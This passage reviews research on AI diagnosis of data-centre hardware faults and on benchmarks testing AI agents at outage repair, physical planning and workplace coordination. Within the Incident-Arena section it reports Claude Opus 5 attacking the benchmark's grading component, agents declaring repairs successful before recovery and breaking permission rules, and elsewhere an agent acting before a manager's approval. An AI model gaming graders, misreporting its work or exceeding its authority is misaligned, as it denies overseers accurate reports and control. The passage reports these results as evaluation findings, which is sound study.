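The H100 estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 225 repairs. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in downtime is about 3% to 33%, compared with about 11% to 21% for the TPU servers. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because the calculation treats repairs as independent and some servers break repeatedly.

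Although the system is very accurate, it reduces downtime by less than a fifth, partly because the old rules were already good and partly because diagnosis takes little of the time. Each round of tests takes many hours, and Wen and colleagues note that waiting for a technician takes even longer. If every round took equally long, the saving would be roughly one round in six. Even a perfect diagnosis would leave one visit to the rack and one more round of tests, so any further large savings would have to come from faster tests or faster technician visits.

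The reduction in quality-assurance time matters most for commissioning, where spare servers can't make up for the delay. Google must have a certain share of a new cluster working before handing it over. If the contract requires 980 of 1,000 servers and 100 need repair, Google can hand over the cluster after repairing 80, so it measures how long the 80th repair takes rather than the average. HardwareDx saved more time on this measure than on the average because it helps most with complicated faults, which take the most rounds.

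Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than most operators publish, but it compares one piece of software with another. No group of servers went straight to expert technicians, so the trial can't show whether HardwareDx diagnoses faults better than they do. Google also keeps the repair records confidential, so outsiders can't check the labels or test whether the results would hold at a company with fewer tests and less orderly records.

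### New hardware comes without a history

A new type of accelerator brings unfamiliar parts, tests and faults. At first an operator has few servers that use it, so few break and experts have few repairs to label. Collecting enough data to train a strong model from scratch can take more than a year. For one recent TPU platform, Google had only 245 labelled cases.

HardwareDx partly avoids this problem by learning from older hardware first. Google trained it on H100 servers and then adapted it to the H200, the next model in NVIDIA's range. When the H200 became generally available, HardwareDx got 72% of test repair jobs right, compared with 60% for the engineers' rules and 52% for an earlier version of the software that had learned only from H200 data. Four months later, HardwareDx reached 94%.

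People struggle with new hardware too, because nobody has yet seen how it breaks. The engineers' rules were wrong on four jobs in ten. The software is weakest during commissioning, though, when a company is waiting for its newest cluster. The H200 is also very similar to the H100, and what the model had learned would probably help less on a server with a very different layout.

### Machines that are slow but not broken

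HardwareDx diagnoses servers after they have failed and left their training jobs, so it may never examine a server that merely runs slowly. *GUARD*, a paper on detecting slow servers, explains that standard health checks often miss them because the checks mainly test whether the hardware works correctly.

Such slowdowns add up in synchronous training. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 accelerators that lost 7% of its computing time to intermittent slowdowns. The paper's monitoring system has run on a Tencent cluster of more than 10,000 accelerators for over six months. It records how long each operation takes and compares accelerators that should be doing identical work. It groups operations of similar length and keeps only the count, median and 99th percentile for each group, which shrinks the most detailed data by a factor of about 3,700. The monitoring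 slows training by less than 2%.

Three automatic checks detect unusual training steps, slow phases within a step and slow individual operations. Engineers then examine detailed timelines to confirm the cause. In one job on about 500 accelerators, the first two checks detected nothing because training was consistently slow. The third showed that communication in one group took much longer than in other groups. Engineers ran a targeted test on that group and traced the problem to faulty PCIe links in two machines. Training returned to its expected speed after the repair.

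Better data can also prevent a pointless repair. In a job on about 10,000 accelerators, the time per training step rose from 30 seconds to more than 90. Another monitoring system reported that a port was down on one server, so operations staff scheduled a network repair. ARGUS showed that the delay came from eight accelerators that were slow at calculation, which doesn't use the network. Staff replaced the affected servers and training recovered immediately.

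The automatic checks miss some faults. In another job, an engineer reading the timings by hand noticed that one accelerator took 173 milliseconds to do work that took its peers 92. None of the checks had raised an alarm, because the job trained on images of different sizes and normal timings varied by more than that difference. Zhou and colleagues chose five cases to illustrate the system, so the cases can't show how often the checks miss a fault or flag a healthy machine.

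### Finding wrong numbers during training

Silent data corruption is even harder to spot, because it doesn't always slow the server down. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective accelerators from ByteDance's clusters. The defective devices' temperatures, clock speeds, memory-error counts and status registers looked just like those of healthy ones. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices, because many failed only on certain calculations with certain numbers.

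ByteDance now checks the calculations themselves while training continues, using a system described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). One of its methods checks matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, by calculating the sum of the result in a second way. Suppose an accelerator multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct answer is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. Adding up each of the matrix's rows first gives 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If the accelerator had returned (13, 18), its answer would add up to 31, and the totals would not match.

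Training uses low-precision numbers, so small rounding differences are normal. The system therefore calculates the totals more precisely and adjusts its threshold to recent differences. When a difference looks suspicious, it repeats that piece of the calculation when the accelerator would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit.

A second method adds even less overhead. To save memory, training often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The system stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the fingerprint of the second. A healthy accelerator should produce the same fingerprint both times.

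Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents of silent data corruption during 35 million accelerator-hours and traced them to 13 faulty accelerators. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have one faulty device about every 11 days. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The checks for corruption slowed training by 0.86%.

Lei and colleagues also tried the system on eight machines that were known to have corrupted data. It detected all eight, whereas the manufacturer's tests detected two. The comparison puts the manufacturer's tests at a disadvantage, because all eight machines had passed stress tests before joining the cluster. ByteDance also repeated whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes to look for faults that its system had missed. It found one, in a part of the model that the checks didn't cover. There may be others that none of these methods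 detected.

After training goes wrong, ByteDance can replay it using a method that Zheng and colleagues describe. The system splits the cluster into two halves, gives them the same data, and compares the results to find the group of machines where they differ. Training resumes without that group within an hour, and a more detailed replay identifies the defective accelerator in less than another hour. This work used to take engineers several days. By mid-2026 the method had found 40 defective accelerators.

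The replay works only because ByteDance has removed ordinary sources of variation from its training software, such as the order in which accelerators add their results. Otherwise, healthy machines would also produce different results. As a side effect, detailed monitoring reduced the error rate on two defective accelerators, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations.

### Agents that investigate

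HardwareDx and the ByteDance systems are specialised tools, not AI agents that decide what to look at next. Tencent has started giving ARGUS's findings to agents, which combine them with the layout of the training job and past faults and run further diagnostic tools. Zhou and colleagues say this has cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, but they call the experience preliminary and give no number of cases or error rate. Confirming the cause still depends on engineers' expertise.

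*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) gives more detail about an agent at Meta that investigates incidents in the company's recommendation and ranking services, where the cause is usually a change to software, data or configuration. A lead agent forms hypotheses and sends other agents to gather evidence, while a reviewer agent checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The system records whether a search found nothing or failed, because a query that times out doesn't prove that an error is absent.

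Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It didn't narrow the search in the other 40% or so. HardwareDx has an easier task because it chooses among the parts of one server, after hours of tests designed to distinguish them. The evidence Diviner needs may be in any of many services, some of which change during the investigation.

Meta's staff resolved incidents about 52% faster when they had Diviner's help. Unlike Google, Meta did not assign cases at random, so the assisted incidents may have differed in other ways. Special alerts also start Diviner about half an hour before an incident reaches the threshold for alerting people, so some of the benefit could come from that head start.

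Meta's staff decide whether and how to act on Diviner's advice, whereas HardwareDx's diagnosis leads directly to an instruction for a technician. This may be because reversing the wrong change in a live service could affect millions of users, while reseating the wrong cable in a server already out of use only wastes some time.

### Which faults need someone at the rack

At Google, software decides on most repairs and people carry them out. This is strong evidence that AI can diagnose hardware faults without a body. The published inputs to HardwareDx are sensor readings, test results, logs and earlier repairs. They include no photographs or technicians' descriptions of what they saw, though Google keeps a few inputs secret.

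Whether a diagnosis needs physical access depends on the fault:

| Fault | How to find it | Physical access needed for diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Two accelerators missing from the same PCIe chain | Test results and the server's wiring | No |
| An accelerator that calculates slowly | Timings from accelerators doing the same work | No |
| Silent data corruption | Checks during training, or a replay | No |
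| A weak link with several possible causes | Reseating or swapping parts one at a time, then retesting | Yes, for each trial |
| Hot air leaking through gaps between switches | Looking at the rack | Yes, unless a camera covers it |
| Dirt on the end of a fibre | An inspection scope, or cleaning the fibre and retesting | Yes |

Swapping a part on the weak link is both a repair and a test. If the link recovers with a new cable, the old cable was probably the cause. Software can choose which part to swap and interpret the result, but a person has to make the swap.

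A machine can pass its tests after an attempted repair and still be faulty. Lei and colleagues describe an accelerator with a known memory fault that passed every test after engineers rebooted it. A month later it began corrupting data again, and the manufacturer's tool reported the same fault as before. Engineers could detect the problem from a long record of the machine's behaviour, but not by being at the rack. Software can keep such records for every machine in a cluster.

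People still handle the hardest cases at Google, about 6% on H100 servers and 17% on the TPU platform. Wen and colleagues do not report how the experts solve them. If the experts mostly study the logs more closely, a capable agent with the same access could take over much of that work. If they notice a bent pin or a cable that feels loose, an agent would need cameras or a robot, or at least a technician who records such details. But people handled 17% of the H100 cases under the old rules, and HardwareDx took over nearly two-thirds of those without any new way to see or touch the machine.

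## Controlled tests of AI agents on outages and physical reasoning

Google's experts had to judge HardwareDx from repair records, which don't always show which part was broken. Researchers can avoid that problem by causing the fault themselves. In an outage benchmark, they set up a working computer system, introduce a fault, give an AI agent access to logs and commands, and compare its answer with the fault they introduced. Nearly all of these faults are in software, which researchers can break and restore thousands of times without damaging anything.

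### One test from start to finish

Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, test agents on emulated company and campus networks, in which every router and computer is a small software container. One of their scenarios uses a network of 30 devices:

1. The benchmark changes the netmask on a computer called pc1, whose address is 1.0.0.5. The netmask tells a computer which addresses belong to its own local network. Before the change, every address starting with 1 was local. Afterwards, only 1.0.0.4 to 1.0.0.7 are. The gateway through which pc1 reaches other networks has the address 1.0.0.1, so pc1 can no longer reach it.
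2. Automatic commands confirm that the fault has taken effect.
3. The agent receives a user's trouble ticket, an overview of the network and 22 tools for testing connections, reading settings and running commands. It has 20 turns, and the true cause stays hidden.
4. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, reads pc1's address and routes and sees a connection test fail. It names pc1 as the faulty device, explains that the gateway now lies outside the local network, and proposes restoring the old netmask and the route through the gateway.
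5. A second AI model grades the report against the hidden answer. Claude Code earns 0.7 points for finding the right device and setting and 0.3 for explaining the gateway problem, which makes a full score of 1 for the diagnosis. The proposed repair would work, so it also scores 1. For reasoning, the grader gives 8, 9 and 8 out of 10 for evidence, logic and completeness, or 0.83 overall.

### Repairs that have to last

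Claude Code only had to describe that repair, whereas *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to carry out repairs on live business software. Its 20 human-built tasks use a workplace chat application, an online shop and a company-management system. The chat application alone runs as 35 separate components, and simulated users keep sending it traffic.

The agent has one hour. It can read measurements and logs but change only what its permissions allow. After the agent declares the incident over, the benchmark checks for three minutes whether the application handles new traffic quickly and without errors. The benchmark also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. An agent fails if it damages protected data or changes an off-limits setting. In every task, a scripted correct repair passes and doing nothing fails.

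Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time on average across its settings for how long to reason, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 44%. The weakest model passed 26%. The paper's figures for GPT-6 Astra's best setting range from 60% to 65%. Twenty tasks are too few to tell which of the leading models is best, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's average runs from 43% to 74%.

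Fu and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. They cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repair in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. The gap between people and agents may be much smaller on Incident-Arena, where agents do far better, but nobody has measured it.

Finding the right repair was often the easier part. Agents typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts, they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those 1,638 attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered. A backlog of delayed work might still have been draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records to clear up. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by adjusting a setting it had already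 corrected. Agents that stopped making changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued.

More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with the same five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues made a repair impossible by having a hidden process restore a database fault about once a second. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 attempts, each time because a single test had happened to work before the fault returned. Hardware can also seem fixed when it isn't, as ByteDance's rebooted accelerator did. A robot would not have prevented any of these mistakes, because an agent that stops checking too early would do so whether it had changed a setting or a cable.

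Operators also need to know whether an agent will stay within its permissions. Off-limits changes were the main reason for about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, compared with 31% of Grok 4.7's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The worst case in Incident-Arena came from an early version of a task, whose instructions didn't say what the agent had to submit. Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the grading component and attacked it instead of finishing the task. Such behaviour gives operators a reason to limit tool access, even where wider access would make diagnosis easier.

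### Sixty faults in an hour

On-call engineers often face several problems at once without knowing how many. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recreates this by injecting about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with about six active at any time. Some are plausible code changes that have passed their tests. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes, gives it all the alerts so far and its earlier notes, and stops it after 110 seconds. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it works before then.

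An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to the right alerts, another third by naming the service and the code or setting responsible, and the last third by repairing it. Each step counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. One method linked 76.8% of faults to their alerts but never found a cause, so it scored 76.8 ÷ 3, or 25.6 out of 100.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round to diagnose them and plan repairs. A program that used only fixed rules came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

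Tian and colleagues describe two runs with the same type of fault. In each, a service has the wrong label for the version of a program it should load, and the remedy is to roll back to the previous version. The best-scoring method rolled back three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered two minutes before the deadline. In the other run, Claude Code also identified the faulty service, but it first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a third that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then rolled back with two minutes left, which was too late for the service to recover.

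These scores reflect overload more than agents' basic ability to repair a fault. The test deliberately produces sixty faults an hour, far more than a normal service would have, and no people took it. The two models tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not the strongest available. One of the simpler agents handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when a run had only five, compared with none in the full test, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways. On SREGym, an earlier benchmark that usually presents one fault at a time, agents have reached 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair.

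Commissioning a cluster also produces many faults at once, as it did at Imbue, but an agent there would have had much longer than 110 seconds to work out which alerts were related.

### Diagnosis from saved evidence

Some benchmarks leave out the repair and test only whether an agent can find the cause in saved records. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 such tasks. In one, users can't reach a website, and the agent has to search alerts, logs and a map of the services for the cause, which is a network rule that blocks all of the site's ports.

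On ITBench-AA, an agent scores zero for an outage if it misses any true cause, and it loses marks for naming anything else. If an outage has two causes and the agent names both along with two components that weren't at fault, it scores 50%. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and the announcement stressed that every leading model scored below half. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page showed the top three models above half, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, used the fewest turns per task but was not in the top three. Progress over a longer period is harder to measure because the original 2025 benchmark used different tasks. Jha et al.'s *ITBench* reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the outages in that benchmark.

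Agents on ITBench-AA typically err by blaming too many things for an outage. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Agents that kept searching tended to add side effects of the fault to their answer, or the tool the researchers had used to inject it. Blaming that tool is a mistake only under the test's rules, since the tool did cause the outage.

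### Simple set-ups beat elaborate ones

A language model needs a program to feed it data and carry out its commands. Many researchers have built such programs specifically for diagnosing outages, with fixed stages, written procedures and several specialised agents that vote. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five of these with three much simpler set-ups. The simplest calls a model once with prepared evidence. Another lets the model query the data itself, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs.

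The comparison used RCAtlas, a set of 90 validated cases from eight public collections. Averaged over three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups ranked a true cause first in 65–77% of cases and the specialised agents in 16–53%. Statistical methods without a language model did so in 6–39%. Codex reached 88.9% with GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort, and each case took under five minutes and cost about 26 cents.

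One case helps explain the difference. In an online shop, a service called "inventory" stopped receiving requests because of a wrong setting. It produced no errors of its own. The errors appeared in the shopping cart, which could not connect to it. The methods searched for the cause in different ways:

- The query-writing agent found the cart's failing calls and then 1,291 log lines in which the inventory service had refused its connection. It checked the inventory service's traffic, saw that it had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and named the right service.
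- One specialised agent followed a written procedure that had no step for reading logs. It blamed the cart.
- Another followed failing requests from service to service. It also stopped at the cart, because a service that receives no requests has no failing ones to follow.
- Two statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen, so they ranked the inventory service's collapsing traffic near the bottom.

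Meta's stall detector similarly looks for the accelerator that never joined an operation. For Meta's detector, an engineer had to recognize that missing activity can be a symptom, whereas the query-writing agent worked this out from the data.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy. Among the specialised agents, those with more fixed steps were not consistently worse, and in SRE-Marathon the methods with the most fixed structure did best. Differences in available time may explain why the results conflict, since agents had up to an hour for each RCAtlas case and less than two minutes per round in SRE-Marathon. The choice of model also mattered. Moving from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points for the two set-ups that investigate in several steps, while telling the same model to reason for longer added only two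 to four.

### When the report is wrong

All 90 RCAtlas cases contained a real fault. In practice, someone may report a problem that has already gone away or never existed. ORCA-bench, which Gong and colleagues published in 2026 to test whether agents are ready for on-call work, includes such cases. According to Fu and colleagues, it has 884 incidents and 195 controls in which nothing is wrong, all based on recorded telemetry. The benchmark also varies how specific the problem report is and whether several faults occur together. The weakest model tested gave an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

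FaulT-Bench varies the accuracy of the user's ticket. Across its 200 scenarios, 80 tickets are accurate, 24 name the wrong device, 24 give the wrong cause and 72 report a fault in a healthy network. Tseng and colleagues found that naming the wrong device or cause made little difference, because the real fault left evidence that contradicted the ticket. On healthy networks, however, Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the runs it finished, an agent using GPT-5 in 16%, and an agent called SADE in 24%. SADE used the same model as Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with added written playbooks for finding faults. The agents often disproved the user's complaint but kept looking until they found a harmless anomaly to report as the fault.

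The wording of the ticket made a large difference. When a non-technical user confidently blamed a particular component, the three agents wrongly reported a fault in 16% of finished runs on average. That figure rose to 35% when the user admitted to not knowing the cause, and to 47% when the ticket also left out addresses and device names. A definite claim, even a false one, gives an agent something to check. Claude Code did worst on the vaguest tickets, reporting a fault in 74% of the runs it finished and running out of turns before answering in about half of all runs. Both underlying models are now old, so current agents may do better.

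These results are directly relevant to an agent that relies on people to tell it what is happening in a data centre. A technician who reports only that "a light was flickering" somewhere in a row gives the agent much less to check than one who names the rack, server and port. An operator could reduce the problem by requiring those details on a form and by letting the agent close a ticket with the finding that nothing is wrong.

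### What simulated outages leave out

| Test | Evidence the agent receives | Who carries out the repair | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | Live measurements and logs | The agent, through software | 60–65% of tasks passed at the best setting |
| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | Live alerts, logs, measurements and code | The agent, through software | Best score 41.3 out of 100 |
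| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis | A saved snapshot | Nobody | Best score 56.2% |
| RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues | Saved telemetry, the time of the incident and a list of suspects | Nobody | True cause first in up to 88.9% of cases |
| FaulT-Bench, Tseng and colleagues | A ticket and commands on an emulated network | Nobody | False alarms on 11–24% of healthy networks |

None of these tests includes a failing chip or a dirty fibre. FaulT-Bench runs real routing software over virtual cables, so a command can create and undo a "link failure". The agents also receive all the sensor data they need. RCAtlas leaves out cases with no detectable trace of the fault in the telemetry. This makes the test fair but excludes faults that only someone at the rack could find.

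Gathering evidence also takes almost no time or effort in these tests. An agent can run 31 queries in a few minutes and try another if one fails. With a weak physical link, each try would require a technician's visit and hours of retesting. The agent would therefore need to choose the most informative part to swap, a skill that a benchmark with instant answers barely tests.

In other ways, the tests may underrate agents. The agent has usually not seen the system before and lacks the notes and records of past incidents that an operator could give it. Test deadlines can also be much tighter than those for repairing a server that has already been removed from the cluster.

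OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test from OpenAI, is closer to a training team's work. It consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model receives code and records from the time and has to explain what went wrong, for example why a training measurement looked odd. OpenAI's 2025 models solved only a few percent of the problems, but those scores are too old to indicate what GPT-6 Astra or its successors can do. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could have decided which records to collect while the problem was happening.

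### Reasoning about physical objects

An agent that can't do physical work can still direct a person who can, provided it understands what is physically possible. Karvonen's *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025) reports a test of this in machining. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had worked as a machinist, showed leading models a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a milling machine and a lathe, a job most machinists would consider routine.

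Most of the models failed at the first step, seeing the part correctly. They missed holes and flat surfaces or described features that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, identifying most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still would not have worked. In one common mistake, it planned to clamp the end of the part that needed a hole, then rotate the whole clamp to drill there, which would have left the clamp in the way.

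Gemini also overlooked how easily the part would bend. A common rule is to take special care when a part is more than three times as long as it is wide, and this one was more than ten times as long. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested supporting the far end, which is the textbook remedy but could make such a thin brass part bow. An experienced machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to its final width in one deep pass, so the uncut metal keeps the part stiff. This technique goes against the usual advice to take several light cuts, and machinists tend to learn it from a mentor.

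The test covered one part and relied on one person's judgement, and every model in it is now more than a year and a half old. It shows how a model can know the textbook material and still give impossible instructions, but it is not evidence that models in late 2026 do the same. Newer benchmarks test some of the same skills. In one from Google DeepMind, now run by Artificial Analysis, agents read architectural drawings, engineering schematics and other dense files and produce the documents that a professional would. Most of the 2025 models went wrong when reading the drawing, although Gemini's plans show that reading it correctly is not enough to produce a workable plan.

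Replacing a part in a server requires less invention than planning how to machine one, because the manufacturer designed the part to be removed and the operator has already written the repair plan. It still requires some of the same spatial reasoning, so a model that did not account for a clamp might also not account for the fragile cables around an accelerator.

Karvonen argues that models may be slow to improve at physical work because the knowledge is mostly tacit and mistakes can be expensive or take years to show. Simulation could help with some of this, since existing software can simulate most operations on a computer-controlled milling machine. Data-centre repair gives faster feedback than machining, because a server passes or fails its tests within hours. Repair records like Google's can teach a model which part to replace, but not how the technician removed a tight connector without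 disturbing the cable beside it.

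## Trials on real work and the problem of informal coordination

Tacit knowledge includes physical skills, such as freeing a tight connector, and knowledge about people, such as who has heard what, who can spare some machines, and whose warnings others take seriously. Outage benchmarks leave out most of the knowledge about people.

### Two days' delay over a rumour

In this invented example, an engineer is preparing a two-month training run on 1,200 servers. Over lunch, someone from the network team mentions that a supplier's field technician has doubts about the new firmware for the network cards. Links have been dropping at another customer's site. The supplier has announced nothing, and the technician was not supposed to talk about it.

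The engineer wants to compare the old and new firmware on 16 servers, but every server belongs to a team. One colleague has 16 that she doesn't need until Thursday, and she lends them because the engineer lent her some in the spring. After a day of heavy traffic, the new firmware has dropped several links and the old firmware none. The engineer then asks the training team to hold the run for two days while staff reinstall the old version everywhere.

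The team's lead hesitates because the delay would leave 9,600 accelerators idle. If the bad firmware stopped the run five times a day for ten minutes each time, the team would lose 50 hours over 60 days, about as much as the delay. Nobody knows how often the firmware would stop the run, so the lead can't calculate whether the delay would save time. The lead agrees to it partly because the engineer has given similar warnings before and been right.

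An AI agent would have missed the lunch, and it couldn't have found the remark by searching the company's records. The operator could ask staff to post such remarks in a channel the agent reads, but a technician speaking in confidence may not want the remark written down. An agent that did hear the rumour would also have to act on it without exposing the source.

The agent might read the scheduler and find the idle servers faster than the engineer did, but it would still need some standing to ask for them. The colleague owes it no favors and may not be sure that a request from an agent deserves an answer. An agent that starts each task afresh also has no memory of who lent what to whom.

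Only the lead has the authority to delay the run, so the engineer has to persuade the lead, as an agent would. The agent could run the same test and present the same numbers, but it would not have a record of good warnings like the engineer's unless somebody had kept one for it.

### Real work without the colleagues

Trials on tasks that need little coordination can help show whether agents also fail at work for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has run several such trials on its own staff's work.

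In the latest trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and graded their output by hand against Epoch's standard for employees. None met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

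Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led a round of Epoch's tests, each meeting 65% of the items on a grading list. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published three weeks after the results, points out that an employee would have to redo a piece of work that met only 65% of the items. If Epoch kept the same tasks and grading, Anthropic's model gained 17 points over its previous version and OpenAI's gained none. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

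The errors in that round had little to do with other people. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Lack of informal contact didn't cause this mistake, though a colleague glancing at the draft would probably have asked about the missing answers and might have caught it.

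Missing context played a larger part in a trial from February 2026, in which Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his organisation's tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's date for even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | Claude Code built a working site whose predictions were badly wrong | Late 2027 |
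| Write an article from supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had too many small errors after about forty comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the text to one of them and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho blames the article's problems as much on data analysis and graphs as on Claude's lack of context about his preferences. Moving an article takes him about two hours of tedious clicking, and the agents failed at this task because they used a browser poorly. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, with models that are now old, so the forecasts are one person's guesses from an early starting point.

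Freelance work needs even less contact with an organisation, because client and contractor already deal at a distance. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI agent's result with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Agents also do poorly at solo research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best agent achieved 15% of that paper's gains with thousands of dollars' worth of accelerator time.

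Agents therefore have weaknesses that better access to colleagues would not fix. High scores on such tasks also would not prove that an agent could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, looked at the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained to prove this.

### A workday among simulated colleagues

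These tests leave out what Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call organisational difficulty, which comes from having to get the goal, the inputs and the permission to act from other people. A task's technical difficulty is what remains once someone has all three. For example, working out employees' service dates after a merger is simple arithmetic, but the facts may be spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and some former employees, and some may conflict or be confidential. Of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, only 118 claim to test any organisational condition, and hardly any involve work with colleagues.

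*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on technically easy work where the difficulty lies in dealing with colleagues. The agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a job title and a folder of background material, and receives work by email, chat and calendar. A language model plays each colleague, with that person's own goals and authority. Each turn the agent takes advances the simulated time by 30 seconds, so waiting for an answer can mean missing a deadline. To pass, the agent must meet every check, some of which require an action and others forbid one.

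In one task, the agent runs a television station's schedule and has to move a show. It updates the listings and tells everyone who needs to know. In two of three attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. The equivalent mistake in the firmware example would be telling the supplier that the run was on hold before the lead had decided.

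GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the eleven models, passing 68.2% of days on a single attempt. On tasks with three graded attempts, it passed 84.0% at least once but 50.0% every time. The lower figure matters more for an agent with real colleagues, because the agent can't repeat the day.

On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, 76.3% of the organisational checks that didn't concern discretion or fairness, and 61.3% of those that did. Letting a model reason for longer led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back when it should have. A common mistake was to reveal a secret in the wording of a refusal to share it.

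People also found these days hard. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the agent's job. Those working without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of their days. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, the average agent beat them by 26 points on technical checks and by 21 on organisational checks other than discretion. On discretion the two were about even. The comparison favours the agents, because the people worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time and were new to the company. An experienced employee of the company might do far better.

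CoworkerBench tests coordination by making everything else easy. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, took a more direct approach and gave agents the same task under different arrangements of knowledge and authority. They used 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, in three versions:

1. The agent has all the tools and uses them itself.
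2. One assistant has all the tools, and the agent has to send it requests.
3. Six specialists each have some of the tools and facts. None announces what it can do, and the agent has to find out by asking.

All four models did worse with six specialists than with one assistant, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding 65% of the time with six specialists, 11 percentage points less than with one assistant. Newer models were much better at getting the facts. Across the four models, the number of attempts that stopped with a needed fact missing fell from 37 out of 54 to 10 out of 54.

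This is one of the few experiments to hold the task fixed while changing who knows what, but it changes several other things too. The specialists never say "ask Elara instead", as a real colleague might, so asking the wrong one doesn't help find the right one. Language models play the specialists, and Hsu and Lu could not tell whether a fact was missing because of a poor question or a poor answer.

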